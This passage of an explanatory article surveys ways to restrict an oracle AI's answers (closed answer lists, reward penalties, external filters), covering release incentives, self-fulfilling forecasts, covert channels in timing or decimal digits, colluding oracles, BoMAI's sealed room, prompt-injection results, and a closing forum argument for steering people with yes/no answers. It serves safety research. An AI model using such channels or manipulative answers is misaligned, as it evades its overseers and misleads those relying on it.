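# Restricting an oracle AI's answers through its action space, its reward or an external filter

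## Oracles, rules on their answers, and three places to enforce them

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that can act on the world only by answering questions. People read the answers and take any further action themselves. The term describes how a system connects to the world more than how it works inside. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that essentially any type of AI can be made into an oracle by constraining its interaction with the world, and some researchers count computer algebra systems as existing oracles. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, put generative models, such as language models, in the same family. A chatbot that only writes text is an oracle in this sense, but it would no longer be one if it had permission to send email or run code.

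Part of the appeal is that a safe oracle is easier to specify than other kinds of safe AI. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to the 2012 paper *Thinking Inside the Box* by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, gives the example of libertarians, communists and environmentalists each building an autonomous AI that they consider safe. Each group would have to build in its own values, but all of them would agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

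Designers who do not trust an oracle to answer freely can restrict its answers in three places. They can build the limit into the interface so that the oracle cannot produce disallowed answers, set the reward so that those answers score worse, or add a separate filter that blocks them before anyone reads them.

### Why confinement is not enough

Confinement blocks every way an oracle AI could escape except by influencing the people who read its answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recounts how Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, tried this himself. He played the confined AI, and other people played gatekeepers who would earn $10 for keeping him in. He persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of five attempts.

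Five informal games between humans are weak evidence, but controlled experiments now exist. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and human persuaders argue policy questions by text with recruited participants. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. In a follow-up, the researchers coached the debaters and held an AI to about 51 words per message and to human writing speed, and the AI's lead fell to zero. The limited AI was still not harmless, since it matched coached debaters who moved opinion by nearly ten points.

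*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a field experiment in which 3,160 people used a chatbot platform. For eight weeks, some of them had a chatbot with instructions to argue covertly against their view of universal basic income. Their attitudes shifted by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. An oracle that slipped influence into otherwise ordinary answers would resemble the covert chatbot more than the open one, so this result is evidence against the more dramatic scenarios, at least for present systems. It is less reassuring when people consult an oracle to make a decision, because a wrong number can mislead someone deciding whether to fund a project without any persuasion.

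An oracle can cause trouble even without a plan to escape. Rubi and Johannes describe a widely trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so either prediction comes true, and something other than accuracy has to determine which one the oracle gives. The problem is worse if the oracle can choose its wording. According to *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), an oracle built to give the answer most likely to become true may well choose a phrasing that makes it come true. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, still list both worries: isolation guarantees little if the AI is misaligned with its users, and advice changes the situation it is about.

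The common element is manipulation, which means choosing an answer for its effect on the reader or the world rather than for its truth.

### The release model

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, reduce the problem to a single choice. A human has just asked a question, and the oracle picks one output from the set

{o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}.

The outputs o₁ to oₙ are ordinary answers, and the interaction ends after any of them. The output e eventually leads to the oracle's release, which gives the highest reward available, so R(e) > R(oᵢ) for every i. An oracle that maximises reward therefore picks e, whatever the question.

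The result assumes that an output like e exists and that the oracle can find it. Armstrong and O'Rourke deliberately make both assumptions by treating the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent. They reason that a design that works in the hardest case will also work in easier ones. The argument holds for any outcome that the reader would not have chosen and that rewards the oracle more than an honest answer, so it still applies if no real system would value release.

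Designers can fix this in three obvious ways. They can remove e from the answers available to the oracle, reward e less than some ordinary answer, or let the oracle choose e but keep it away from anyone who might act on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs. Their low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a short, closed list of answers, and their counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer.

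Whether an output counts as e, though, depends on what happens after somebody reads it. It could be a bribe, a threat, or a plausible blueprint with a flaw in it. Designers cannot write the rule "do not output e" because they do not know which strings count as e. They have to write some other rule and hope that it excludes e.

### A drug trial and three kinds of rule

Suppose a drug company asks an oracle how likely a new drug is to pass its final trial. Without restrictions, the oracle might reply, "72%, or 90% if you give me the patient records and let me choose the hospitals." The company did not ask for the second half of the answer, and cannot easily tell whether it is good science or an attempt to gain access. So the company adopts a rule that the oracle may reply only with a whole percentage from 0 to 100.

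A permitted-output rule is a statement like this one that specifies which answers an oracle may give. The permitted set, L, contains every answer the rule allows, and a disallowed answer is any answer outside L. Here L has 101 members.

Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss a similar question ("will this medical treatment work") and say the answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment when it is time to score the oracle. This example therefore assumes that the company will run the trial whatever number the oracle gives.

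The company's rule concerns the form of an answer. A rule can also concern its content, such as "no advice" or "no threats", or its effect, such as "nothing that changes the reader's plans for the oracle's benefit". The company cares mostly about effect, but it settles for a rule on form because a checker can verify form from the answer alone.

Rules about the form of a reply are easy to check. A program can read the reply character by character and determine, without error, whether it is a whole number in the right range, without knowing anything about drugs or the company. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) makes the same point more generally. If a regular language can describe the banned phrasings (roughly, if a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise them), such a machine can check a text for them in as many steps as the text has characters.

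Enforcing a rule on content requires interpretation. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) distinguish syntactic constraints, such as a ban on slurs from a given list, from semantic ones, such as a ban on instructions for illegal activities. Software can compile syntactic constraints into a structure that captures every text satisfying them, according to *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025). Semantic constraints on attributes such as toxicity or politeness are hard to compile this way, and developers often use a neural network to estimate whether a text meets them. In the drug example, a judge enforcing a "no advice" rule would surely catch the request for patient records. It would have more trouble with "72%, as in trials that enrolled younger patients", which could be a remark or a recommendation depending on the reader.

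For some content rules, no checker can be perfect. Amer and colleagues consider a language model that can produce any finite string. They show that a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one exactly when some algorithm can decide whether a string breaks the rule, since a perfect checker would itself be such an algorithm. No algorithm can separate all true sentences of arithmetic from all false ones, so no checker can perfectly enforce a rule against false arithmetic. Any checker that blocks every falsehood must also block infinitely many truths. Some narrower rules can be enforced perfectly, such as a rule against false statements in arithmetic that uses only addition, where truth is decidable. The theorem doesn't establish how often a checker will err in ordinary use, and errors may be rare.

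If answers have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so a perfect checker exists in principle, if only as an enormous table. Amer and colleagues add that if the rule is undecidable for answers of unrestricted length, no general method can build that table given the length limit. With 101 possible answers, a person could write the table out by hand.

That does not make rules on effect workable. Amer and colleagues prove that no checker can perfectly identify harmful messages to an idealised recipient who carries out any encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They note that this is not a theorem about persuasion, since people are not such recipients. For human readers, the checker would need a model of the reader as well as the text, because the same "12%" is harmless to a company that has already committed its money and decisive for one that has not. And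 the phrase "for the oracle's benefit" refers to why the oracle chose the answer. One oracle may reply "12%" because that is its honest estimate and another because a cancelled drug suits it, and a checker cannot distinguish the two by inspecting identical strings.

### Three places to enforce the rule

The three methods are easier to state in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores. A policy assigns a probability to each possible answer to each question. A reward is the number that an answer earns. An episode is one question, one answer and one reward, after which the oracle has nothing further to gain. Training adjusts the policy over many episodes towards answers that earn more reward. In use, people read the policy's answers and act on them.

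For the drug trial, let F be 1 if the drug passes and 0 if it fails, and let o be the oracle's answer as a fraction. A suitable reward is −(F − o)², one of the scoring rules that Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss. It pays best on average when the oracle reports its actual expectation. If the drug has a 72% chance, an answer of 0.72 earns −0.202 on average and an answer of 0.90 earns −0.234. (This assumes that the answer does not alter the result.)

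The three methods would impose the company's rule as follows:

- With a hard action space, the oracle's interface offers 101 buttons, one for each whole percentage, and has no way to emit anything else.
- With a reward penalty, the oracle can write any text, but in training its designers subtract an amount from the reward whenever they judge a reply to be something other than a whole percentage.
- With an external filter, the oracle can write any text, and a separate program, model or person reads the finished reply and delivers it only if it is a whole percentage.

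Each method matches one of the repairs to the release model. The hard action space makes e unavailable, provided that e is not one of the 101 numbers. The penalty leaves e available but tries to make its reward lower than that of the best permitted answer, so it must exceed the gap between the two rewards. It must also apply before release, because it may be impossible to penalize an oracle after that. This is one reason to apply penalties in training, to practice answers that nobody acts on. The filter leaves the available answers and their rewards unchanged, but stops e from reaching the reader.

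The penalty and the filter both need a detector that checks whether an answer breaks the rule. For the rule "a whole percentage", the detector is a line of code. For "no advice", it is probably another language model, and the method inherits its mistakes. A hard action space needs no detector because its designer decides once, when drawing up the list, which answers are allowed.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom made a similar division in 2012, in a wider survey of ways to control an oracle. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* summarizes it under three headings.

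Capability control covers physical confinement and limits on the information that the oracle can receive or send. The hard action space clearly belongs here, since one of the paper's proposals is to restrict the oracle to answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined". Motivational control shapes what the oracle pursues and includes reinforcement learning, so the reward penalty falls under it. The paper notes that teaching an AI to behave safely by reinforcement is much easier than specifying the right goal explicitly, but that checking what such an AI has learned is much harder.

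Checks and balances are meant to catch an oracle in the early stages of dangerous behaviour. The paper's examples include testing a random sample of the oracle's past answers and putting the same question to several oracles that cannot communicate. The external filter fits this category least neatly, because it inspects answers as those checks do but also blocks them, which limits what the oracle can send. According to the paper, the threat of detection may also affect the oracle's motivation.

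The paper concluded that capability control was already fairly well understood, that checks and balances were probably too uncertain to rely on, and that motivational control had the most room for improvement. Developers have since come to rely heavily on filters. Amer and colleagues write that developers rarely deploy language models alone, and that the usual additions are banned phrases, trained classifiers and a second model as judge. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) start from motivation but still use a filter. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, they propose training a predictor that has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about, and contrast this with earlier attempts to contain a fully formed superintelligence. A layer between the predictor and the world can release an answer, withhold it, or first check it against a forecast of harm.

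### Where the pressure comes from

A rule that holds for typical answers may fail for answers that a person or process has searched for. Optimisation pressure is the strength of that search, including its tendency to find answers that satisfy a rule's wording but defeat its purpose. This pressure has three main sources.

Training is the most familiar place to enforce a rule. The policy produces answers, a scoring model rates them, and an update makes the well-rated ones more likely. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when the scoring model is only a proxy for what people want, the score can keep rising after the quality it stands for has leveled off or begun to fall. Suppose the drug company's detector flags words but not digits. A reply of "72.4139265" would then escape the penalty, and if long decimals happened to score slightly higher, training would make them common even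 if no one intended it. The rule would have failed whether or not the extra digits carried anything dangerous.

Search at answer time has a similar effect without changing the policy. In best-of-N sampling, the system draws N candidate answers and returns the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a larger N may make it easier to find answers that exploit errors in the scoring. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four cases, in which true quality rises throughout, rises and then falls, falls and then rises, or falls from the start as search increases. A filter can create this kind of search by accident if the system draws a new answer each time the filter rejects one, because the system is then searching for an answer that passes the filter.

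The remaining source is the people who question the oracle. Amer and colleagues note that users often get forbidden outputs by deliberately rephrasing a prompt, and that a low average error rate does not limit the loss when an adversary picks the outputs. The user need not be malicious. An analyst at the drug company who finds a bare number unhelpful has good reason to keep trying to get an explanation.

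Repeated attempts are more likely to succeed than a single one because small chances add up. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) makes this point about judging a model by a single refusal. If each attempt independently has probability p of getting a disallowed answer through, then at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If a filter misses one disallowed answer in a hundred, an analyst who draws a hundred such answers from the oracle will get at least one through 63% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. A user learns from each refusal, which raises the odds, while a filter may reject near-identical answers every time, which lowers them. With the 101 buttons p is zero, because a request for an explanation gets a whole percentage no matter how many times the user asks.

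## The hard action space: what a closed list of answers guarantees

A hard action space is an interface, such as the drug company's 101 buttons, that lets an oracle give only answers in the permitted set L. Designers can build one in several ways.

### Menus, number fields and masks

The simplest version is a fixed menu. The designers write the options, the oracle picks one by number, and software displays the text that goes with that number. A bounded number field is nearly as simple. The oracle produces a number and the interface converts it to the nearest permitted value, so 72.4 becomes 72 and 250 becomes 100. (An interface that looked at 72.4 and refused to deliver it would be a filter.)

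Masking does the same job for systems that choose by probability, including language models. Such a system gives every option a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Masking sets the probability of each disallowed option to zero before the system chooses, then scales up the others so that they again add up to one. Let π(a) be the original probability of option a, and π(L) the total probability of all the permitted options. The masked probability is

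π′(a) = π(a) / π(L) if a is in L, and π′(a) = 0 otherwise.

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four options that have equal scores, so each starts with a probability of 0.25. Masking the third option changes the probabilities to 0.33, 0.33, 0 and 0.33. The result would be the same if the third option had started at 0.97 and the others at 0.01 each, because masking preserves the relative odds of the remaining options, whatever the probability of the removed option was.

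In practice, programmers replace the score of a disallowed option with a very large negative number. Huang and Ontañón give −100,000,000 as an example and describe the remaining probability as virtually zero. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero. But if the replacement were only −3 and the other three options each scored 1, the disallowed option would still come up about 0.6% of the time, and a strong search could find it. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025) describes how language-model software can avoid this problem by using minus infinity.

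Masks also affect training. In the four-option case, the training update leaves the removed option's score unchanged. The system learns which permitted option gets the highest reward but nothing about the removed one. An oracle trained with a mask may therefore still favour a disallowed answer, and the restriction lasts only as long as the mask stays on. Huang and Ontañón also found that, in a strategy game, masking worked far better than penalties when there were many invalid moves.

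A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so it needs a new mask at every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the usual method. Software compiles the rule into a finite-state machine, which tracks what the model has written so far, and works out in advance which tokens are allowed in each state. While the model writes, the software only has to look up the current state in a table.

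The table is short for the rule "a whole percentage" if each digit is one token. At the start, the model may write any digit. After "7" it may write another digit or stop. After "10" it may write "0" or stop, and after "72" it can only stop. The reply "72%, or 90% if you give me the patient records" is therefore blocked at the percent sign, before the model can ask for the records.

All this assumes that the software builds the mask correctly. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested four open-source programs that enforce rules written in JSON Schema, a common language for describing which fields a piece of data must have and what may go in them. The programs were run on an official test suite with 45 categories. Guidance let through at least one forbidden output in 1 category, Llamacpp in 7, Outlines in 8 and XGrammar in 38.

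These were early-2025 versions, but the reason for the gap still matters. XGrammar failed to compile rules in only 3 categories, compared with 25 for Guidance, but it accepted rules that it could not fully enforce. A program that rejects rules it cannot handle is much safer, because the designers find out before they ask the oracle anything. OpenAI's own system was an extreme example. It accepted only 9% of the rules in one hard collection, and its outputs complied with every rule it accepted. A list of 101 numbers needs almost none of the features that caused trouble, and the company could test every path through it.

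### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke use this kind of interface for their low-bandwidth oracle. The designers draw up a list L = {l₁, l₂, …, lₘ} that excludes any output that might lead to the oracle's release. The oracle picks one answer from the list, and the reader acts on it. The oracle then receives a reward that depends on both its answer and the events that followed, and the episode ends.

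The list does part of the work of asking the question. Suppose L is a list of companies on a stock exchange and the designers want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank of the chosen company at the end of the week. With five companies, picking the best performer earns 1, the second best earns 0.75 and the worst earns 0. The designers need not explain the question in words, because a capable oracle can infer it from the list and the reward.

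The method also works for questions whose answers nobody can look up afterwards. If a funder wants to know which research project is most likely to succeed, it can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. This judgement can be entirely subjective. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a post offering prizes for good questions to put to an oracle, applies this method to a choice among a million AI safety projects.

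In the release model, a low-bandwidth oracle would still get the most reward from e, the output that leads to its release, but e is not in L, so the oracle has to pick the member of L with the highest reward. More training, more candidate answers or greater intelligence will make the oracle better at finding that member, but cannot add new members to L. The guarantee holds for any reward and any motive because it follows from the interface alone.

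The guarantee is also narrow. It rules out answers outside L but doesn't determine which member of L the oracle picks or whether that answer is true. An answer may even come true because people read it. The guarantee protects the reader only if the answers are safe both individually and in combination, the oracle's reward ends with the episode, and the oracle has no other way to communicate.

### Are the answers on the list safe?

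If the list is short, the designers can consider each answer. For longer lists, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose estimating K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and allowing only messages shorter than K. They give no method for measuring K, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since K depends on the reader. Designers would have to guess K, and cautious ones would choose a low value.

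The safety of an answer also depends on the question. "Yes" is harmless in reply to "will the drug pass its trial?" but could be disastrous in reply to "should we connect you to the hospital's network?" Designers therefore have to vet the list of answers against each new question.

A comment on *Contest* shows how ordinary-looking options can fail. Suppose the designers list several courses of action, one of which would stop a hostile AI that is about to emerge. If the hostile AI would give the oracle maximum reward, the oracle does best by recommending one of the others. The scenario is far-fetched, and it requires the hostile AI to deliver the reward before the episode ends. But the weakness is general. Even designers who write every option themselves may be unable to tell which ones are dangerous, because that can depend on facts only the oracle knows.

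### Bits per answer

A shorter list gives the oracle less room to do anything except answer. One way to measure that room is by the most information one answer can carry, which in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of permitted answers.

| Permitted answers | How many | Bits per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.58 |
| A whole percentage from 0 to 100 | 101 | 6.66 |
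| A percentage to one decimal place | 1,001 | 9.97 |
| An unrounded 64-bit number | up to 2⁶⁴ | up to 64 |

Designers can easily misjudge the last row, because a number looks like a narrow answer but can carry many bits. Computers commonly store numbers with fractions in 64 bits, which is enough space for eight characters of plain text. Limiting the range hardly helps. Roughly a quarter of all 64-bit patterns represent numbers between 0 and 1, so a probability can still carry about 62 bits, nearly all of them in decimal places that no reader needs.

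Rounding the oracle's answer stops it from using the extra digits as a channel. Each decimal place that the interface drops removes about 3.3 bits, and rounding to a whole percentage leaves 6.66 bits. The interface has to do the rounding, because the extra digits are still available as a channel if the designers only ask the oracle to round, or if they display two digits but store the rest in a file that somebody later opens.

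The number of bits in an answer limits how much information it can carry, but is a poor measure of how much harm it can do. A single bit can decide whether a company cancels a drug. Sixty-four bits of decimals have no effect on a reader who sees only a long number and can't decode it. A low bit limit is most useful against dangers that need a lot of content, such as a persuasive argument or a blueprint with a hidden flaw.

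The count also assumes that somebody other than the oracle wrote the options. Suppose the drug company asks the oracle to propose four next steps and then choose one. The guarantee limits the choice to 2 bits, but it doesn't cover the text of the proposals, which can carry as much information as any other free text. The company reads all four, so the oracle could put its request for patient records into option B and then pick option C. It could also write four options that all lead to the same outcome, so that the company only appears to control it.

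### Safe answers in combination

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which designers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. If they ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second for the last 5, the combined answer may not be safe. Each oracle chooses from a list L of 32 safe messages, but together they choose from 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations that nobody has checked, so the safety of L does not imply the safety of L × L.

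The danger depends on when the designers can check the first half of the answer. If they can verify it by itself, they can reward the first oracle, shut it down, and only then run the second, so neither oracle gains anything by contributing to a dangerous message. If they can judge it only after seeing the second half, neither oracle has been rewarded yet when somebody reads the combined message. Each could then get more reward by supplying half of a message that gets them both released. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions break into small parts, each of which people can check before moving on.

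The two oracles may not need to communicate. A commenter on Armstrong's post *Oracle paper* points out that an oracle could treat its own choice as evidence about what other oracles do, since oracles in similar situations would probably reason alike. The commenter was discussing a different design, but the point applies at least as well to two copies of one system that each receive half a question.

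The number of possible combinations grows quickly in ordinary use. If the drug company asks about three drugs in the same week, the three percentages can form 101³ = 1,030,301 combinations, or about 20 bits, which is enough to encode any four-letter word. An analyst who reads three numbers will not see a word in them, but a program that reads thousands of the oracle's numbers and acts on them might respond to an encoded message. The company would have no list of safe combinations to check the numbers against.

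### Does the reward end with the episode?

A single oracle that answers many questions raises the same problem if it maximizes its total reward across them. It could give a series of answers that are dangerous together, even though each is harmless alone. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require the reward to be episodic, so that the oracle maximizes only the reward for its next answer.

One reader of *Oracle paper* asked whether this assumes that the AI will "play nice". Armstrong replied that the designers give the oracle its reward, so they can make that reward episodic and train the oracle episodically too.

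The reply is right about the reward, but it does not settle what the trained system will pursue. Another commenter in the discussion under *Contest* said that designers need grounds to believe training will find a system with the desired property, and that showing such a system would score best is not enough. A system that cares about the long run may give exactly the same answers in training as one that cares only about the current episode, and both would then receive the same episodic reward.

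A hard action space gives some protection here. If the company asks only one question and every possible answer is safe, the oracle's plans for the future don't affect whether it can release itself. The premise becomes important when people keep asking questions, as they presumably will if the answers are useful.

### Closing the other channels

An oracle with 101 buttons may be able to send more than 101 different messages. If it also controls when it presses a button, and the reader can distinguish 60 different seconds, there are 6,060 combinations of button and time. That raises the capacity from 6.66 bits to 12.6. Pressing no button is another possible answer, which the designers may have forgotten to list. The designers can remove the timing choice by releasing answers at a fixed time, and can account for silence by treating it as a default button.

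Other channels are easy to overlook because they look like part of the answer. In accuracy tests by Geng and colleagues, the model filled in two fields, one for its reasoning and one for its final answer. Only the final answer was narrowly restricted, so anyone who reads the reasoning field is still reading free text.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, close the other channels by putting the computer in a sealed room with a human operator. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), displays text of limited length on a screen, and the operator replies with text and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the software ends the episode and sets all remaining rewards to zero before the door opens.

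BoMAI's setup restricts where its words can go and when, but it doesn't impose a hard action space on the words themselves, since BoMAI may write anything that fits on the screen. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who cannot leave the room until the episode is over. By then every reward in the episode is fixed, so a plan to gain power outside the room cannot increase BoMAI's reward.

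The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded in turn by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum and another concrete box with a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves). The computer is built into the inner concrete wall, where the operator can see the screen but cannot reach the hardware. The operator types by blocking laser beams that shine through the glass. If pressure rises in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Cohen and colleagues consider the operator's occupational risk much smaller than a coal miner's, and think a nation or a large company could afford the cost.

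Vibration is the hardest channel to close, because something solid has to hold the glass box up. One proposed fix is to cancel most of the vibration in the support and mask the rest with random noise. In principle, an outside detector could also locate the operator by the neutrinos a human body blocks, but neutrinos pass through almost everything, and a typical person blocks only one every few years.

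A sealed room still doesn't guarantee that the AI will learn how its rewards work. BoMAI has to build its own model of the world from experience, and it might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, which somebody could alter after the operator leaves. If it believed that, it could expect to increase its reward by manipulating the operator. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise models that need a lot of memory to predict what happens within an episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model with this kind of mistake needs more memory than a correct one, since it must keep track of the outside world as well as the room. Under that assumption, they prove that a large enough penalty can bring the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models as close to 1 as desired.

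The theorem's guarantee holds only "eventually", so it doesn't cover the period before BoMAI has settled. For that period, Cohen and colleagues have only informal arguments. They also describe the algorithm as wildly intractable and call their evidence for the memory assumption preliminary. That evidence is a comparison of published game-playing agents, in which agents for larger environments tended to have larger networks.

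The operator also leaves the room remembering everything on the screen. BoMAI has an incentive to be convincing, and its answers will be correct only as far as the operator can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a failure that people can safely fix by trial and error. They take blackmail more seriously, but argue that an operator could defeat a threat by doing nothing after leaving. That argument is reasonable if the operator recognises the threat. A hard action space makes it unnecessary, because an answer limited to a whole-number percentage cannot contain a threat.

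### Typed interfaces for language models

Software developers now use narrow answers against the more immediate problem of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a product review, and the model follows them. In one defence, a quarantined model reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model, which never sees that text, takes the actions. Simple versions pass nothing from the first model to the second, so they are useless when the right action depends on the text's content.

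In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) allow the quarantined model to pass on whole numbers, decimals, true/false values and choices from a list that the application's designer has vetted, but not free text. The model may combine several of these, with a small limit on the length of any list. The software enforces the format with the structured-output features that most model providers offer.

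They built three systems to test the idea. In a shopping agent, the quarantined model reads each customer review and returns two whole numbers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model sees the median scores and the number of reviews. In a calendar agent, the quarantined model turns a stranger's emails into a list of standard time slots. In a software repair agent, it reads a bug report and returns the bug's category, an estimate of the repair's size, and the file and line numbers of suspicious code.

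| System | Attack success without types | Attack success with types | Tasks completed without types | Tasks completed with types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Calendar | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Software repair | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

The design predicts the zeros, since none of the permitted formats could carry an injected command. The completion rates are more informative. They did not fall for the shopping and calendar agents, because a few numbers or time slots held all the information those agents needed. The repair agent completed about a third fewer tasks, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to the role of ordinary language in describing real bugs.

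The repair agent also shows how a menu can have free-text options. A separate planner, which never sees the bug report, writes three repair plans. A judge that has read the report compares them and returns only the number of the best one. If the report contains an attacker's instructions, the planner never reads them, and they can influence only which number the judge returns.

This arrangement carries over only partly to oracles. Jacob and colleagues distrust the data but trust the model when its input is clean. Designers who distrust the oracle itself would gain nothing by having a second copy of it write the list of answers, so they would need a person or a system they trust more to write it.

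The types also differ greatly in how much information they can carry. Two scores from 0 to 10 allow 121 combinations, or just under 7 bits per review. An unrounded fraction, which is on the same approved list, can carry up to 64 bits. Jacob and colleagues argue that numbers are safe because they cannot express an instruction. This is convincing as long as the privileged model treats them as numbers and has no code that converts them into something else. They limit the length of lists to prevent decoding attacks.

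*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes FIDES, a system whose rules can take into account how much information a piece of data can hold. FIDES labels each piece of data with its source and type, and ranks the types by capacity, from true/false values at the bottom to menu choices and then text. A developer can then let a true/false value from an untrusted web page influence an important action, because the page contributes at most 1 bit, but refuse text from the same page. FIDES does not cover side channels such as timing and the length of network packets, so the 1-bit limit applies only to the declared answer.

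Jacob and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks. Running at least two models adds overhead, and finding a good set of fields can take considerable trial and error, as it did for the repair agent. Their method also does not stop misinformation. A dishonest review can cause the quarantined model to return a 9 where an honest reading would give a 2, and the 9 passes through the interface because it is a permitted answer.

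## Steering people with permitted answers

An answer can obey every rule about its form and still manipulate the people who read it. In the drug example so far, the company runs its trial whatever number the oracle gives. Suppose instead that investors will pay for the trial only if the oracle's number is at least 20%. If the trial goes ahead, the drug has a 72% chance of passing. The oracle replies "5%", and the investors leave. The forecast then comes true because the company abandons the trial and records the drug as a failure.

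The oracle needs no hidden agenda to do this, because its reward for accuracy already favours it. Under the scoring rule −(F − o)², the honest answer of 72% earns −0.202 on average. The answer of 5% guarantees that F is 0, so it earns −0.0025. (An answer of 0% would earn slightly more.)

All three methods let this answer through. The interface has a button for 5. The reward penalty doesn't apply, however large it is, because 5% is a whole percentage. The filter delivers the reply because it fits the rule. Even a tighter rule that allowed only "yes" and "no" would not help, because a "no" would drive the investors away just as well.

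The company might instead change the score for abandoned trials. Leaving them unscored, so that the oracle gets 0, makes things slightly worse, since 0 is higher than −0.0025. A very low score, such as −1, gives the oracle a reason to keep trials of bad drugs going. If it expects a drug to pass only 10% of the time, an honest answer ends the trial and earns −1, while an answer of 20% keeps the investors and earns −0.1 on average. No fixed score works for both drugs, because it would have to be below −0.202 to protect the good drug and above −0.1 to get an honest answer about the bad one.

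In Rubi and Johannes's stock-market example, two opposite predictions were both self-fulfilling, and rewarding accuracy did not favor either one. Here, it favors 0%. Forecasts of 72% and 0% are both correct if the investors read them, but a forecast of 0% gets the project cancelled, which makes the outcome certain and earns a better score. More generally, an oracle rewarded for accuracy has a reason to give answers that make the world more predictable.

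*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want self-defeating predictions, which help them prevent the harm predicted. If an oracle predicts a dam failure and engineers prevent it by repairing the dam, the prediction turns out false and the oracle loses its reward for accuracy.

### Top-answer-preserving questions

One response is to choose the questions more carefully. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend that people who always read the oracle's answer ask only about outcomes that do not depend on it, or else ask questions that are "top answer preserving". To define these, they add a blank answer ∅ to the list L, which means that the oracle produces no output. A question with reward R is top-answer-preserving if

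argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)), with o′ ranging over L in both cases.

The left side is the answer that would score best if the oracle had said nothing, and the right side is the answer that scores best when people read it. If the two are the same, reading the answer does not change which answer is best.

The answer may still affect the outcome. Suppose the question is which of five companies' shares will do best next week, and company A would win without the oracle's answer. If the oracle names A, investors buy its shares and A wins by more, but A is still the best answer, so the question passes. The question fails if investors would push whichever company the oracle named to the top, because the oracle could then name any of the five and get the maximum score. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider this the worst kind of question, since the oracle determines the outcome more than it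 describes it.

The drug question fails too, assuming the investors would fund the trial if they heard nothing. The best answer is then 72% if the oracle stays silent and 0% if they read its reply. The question would pass if the investors committed their money beforehand, but then they couldn't use the forecast to decide whether to fund the trial, which may be why they wanted it. They could still use it for decisions that don't affect the result, such as how much factory space to reserve.

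Nobody can tell whether a question is top-answer-preserving from the list of answers alone, because that depends on how people would react to each answer, including the ones the oracle never gives. The definition is useful for choosing questions, but it doesn't give designers a test that software could run.

### Steering with many yes-or-no answers

An argument from an online forum tries to show that even an oracle limited to "yes" and "no" could bring about almost anything if people asked it enough questions. It has seven steps:

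1. The oracle is far more intelligent than its users and pursues a goal that extends beyond the current question.
2. It starts by answering correctly, so people come to trust it.
3. At some point it works out a procedure that people could follow and that would achieve its goal.
4. Every finite procedure has an encoding as a string of zeros and ones.
5. Yes-or-no answers can spell out any such string, for example in reply to "is the first bit 1?"
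6. People trust the oracle and cannot plan as far ahead as it can, so they act on its answers without seeing where they lead.
7. The oracle can therefore get people to carry out the procedure.

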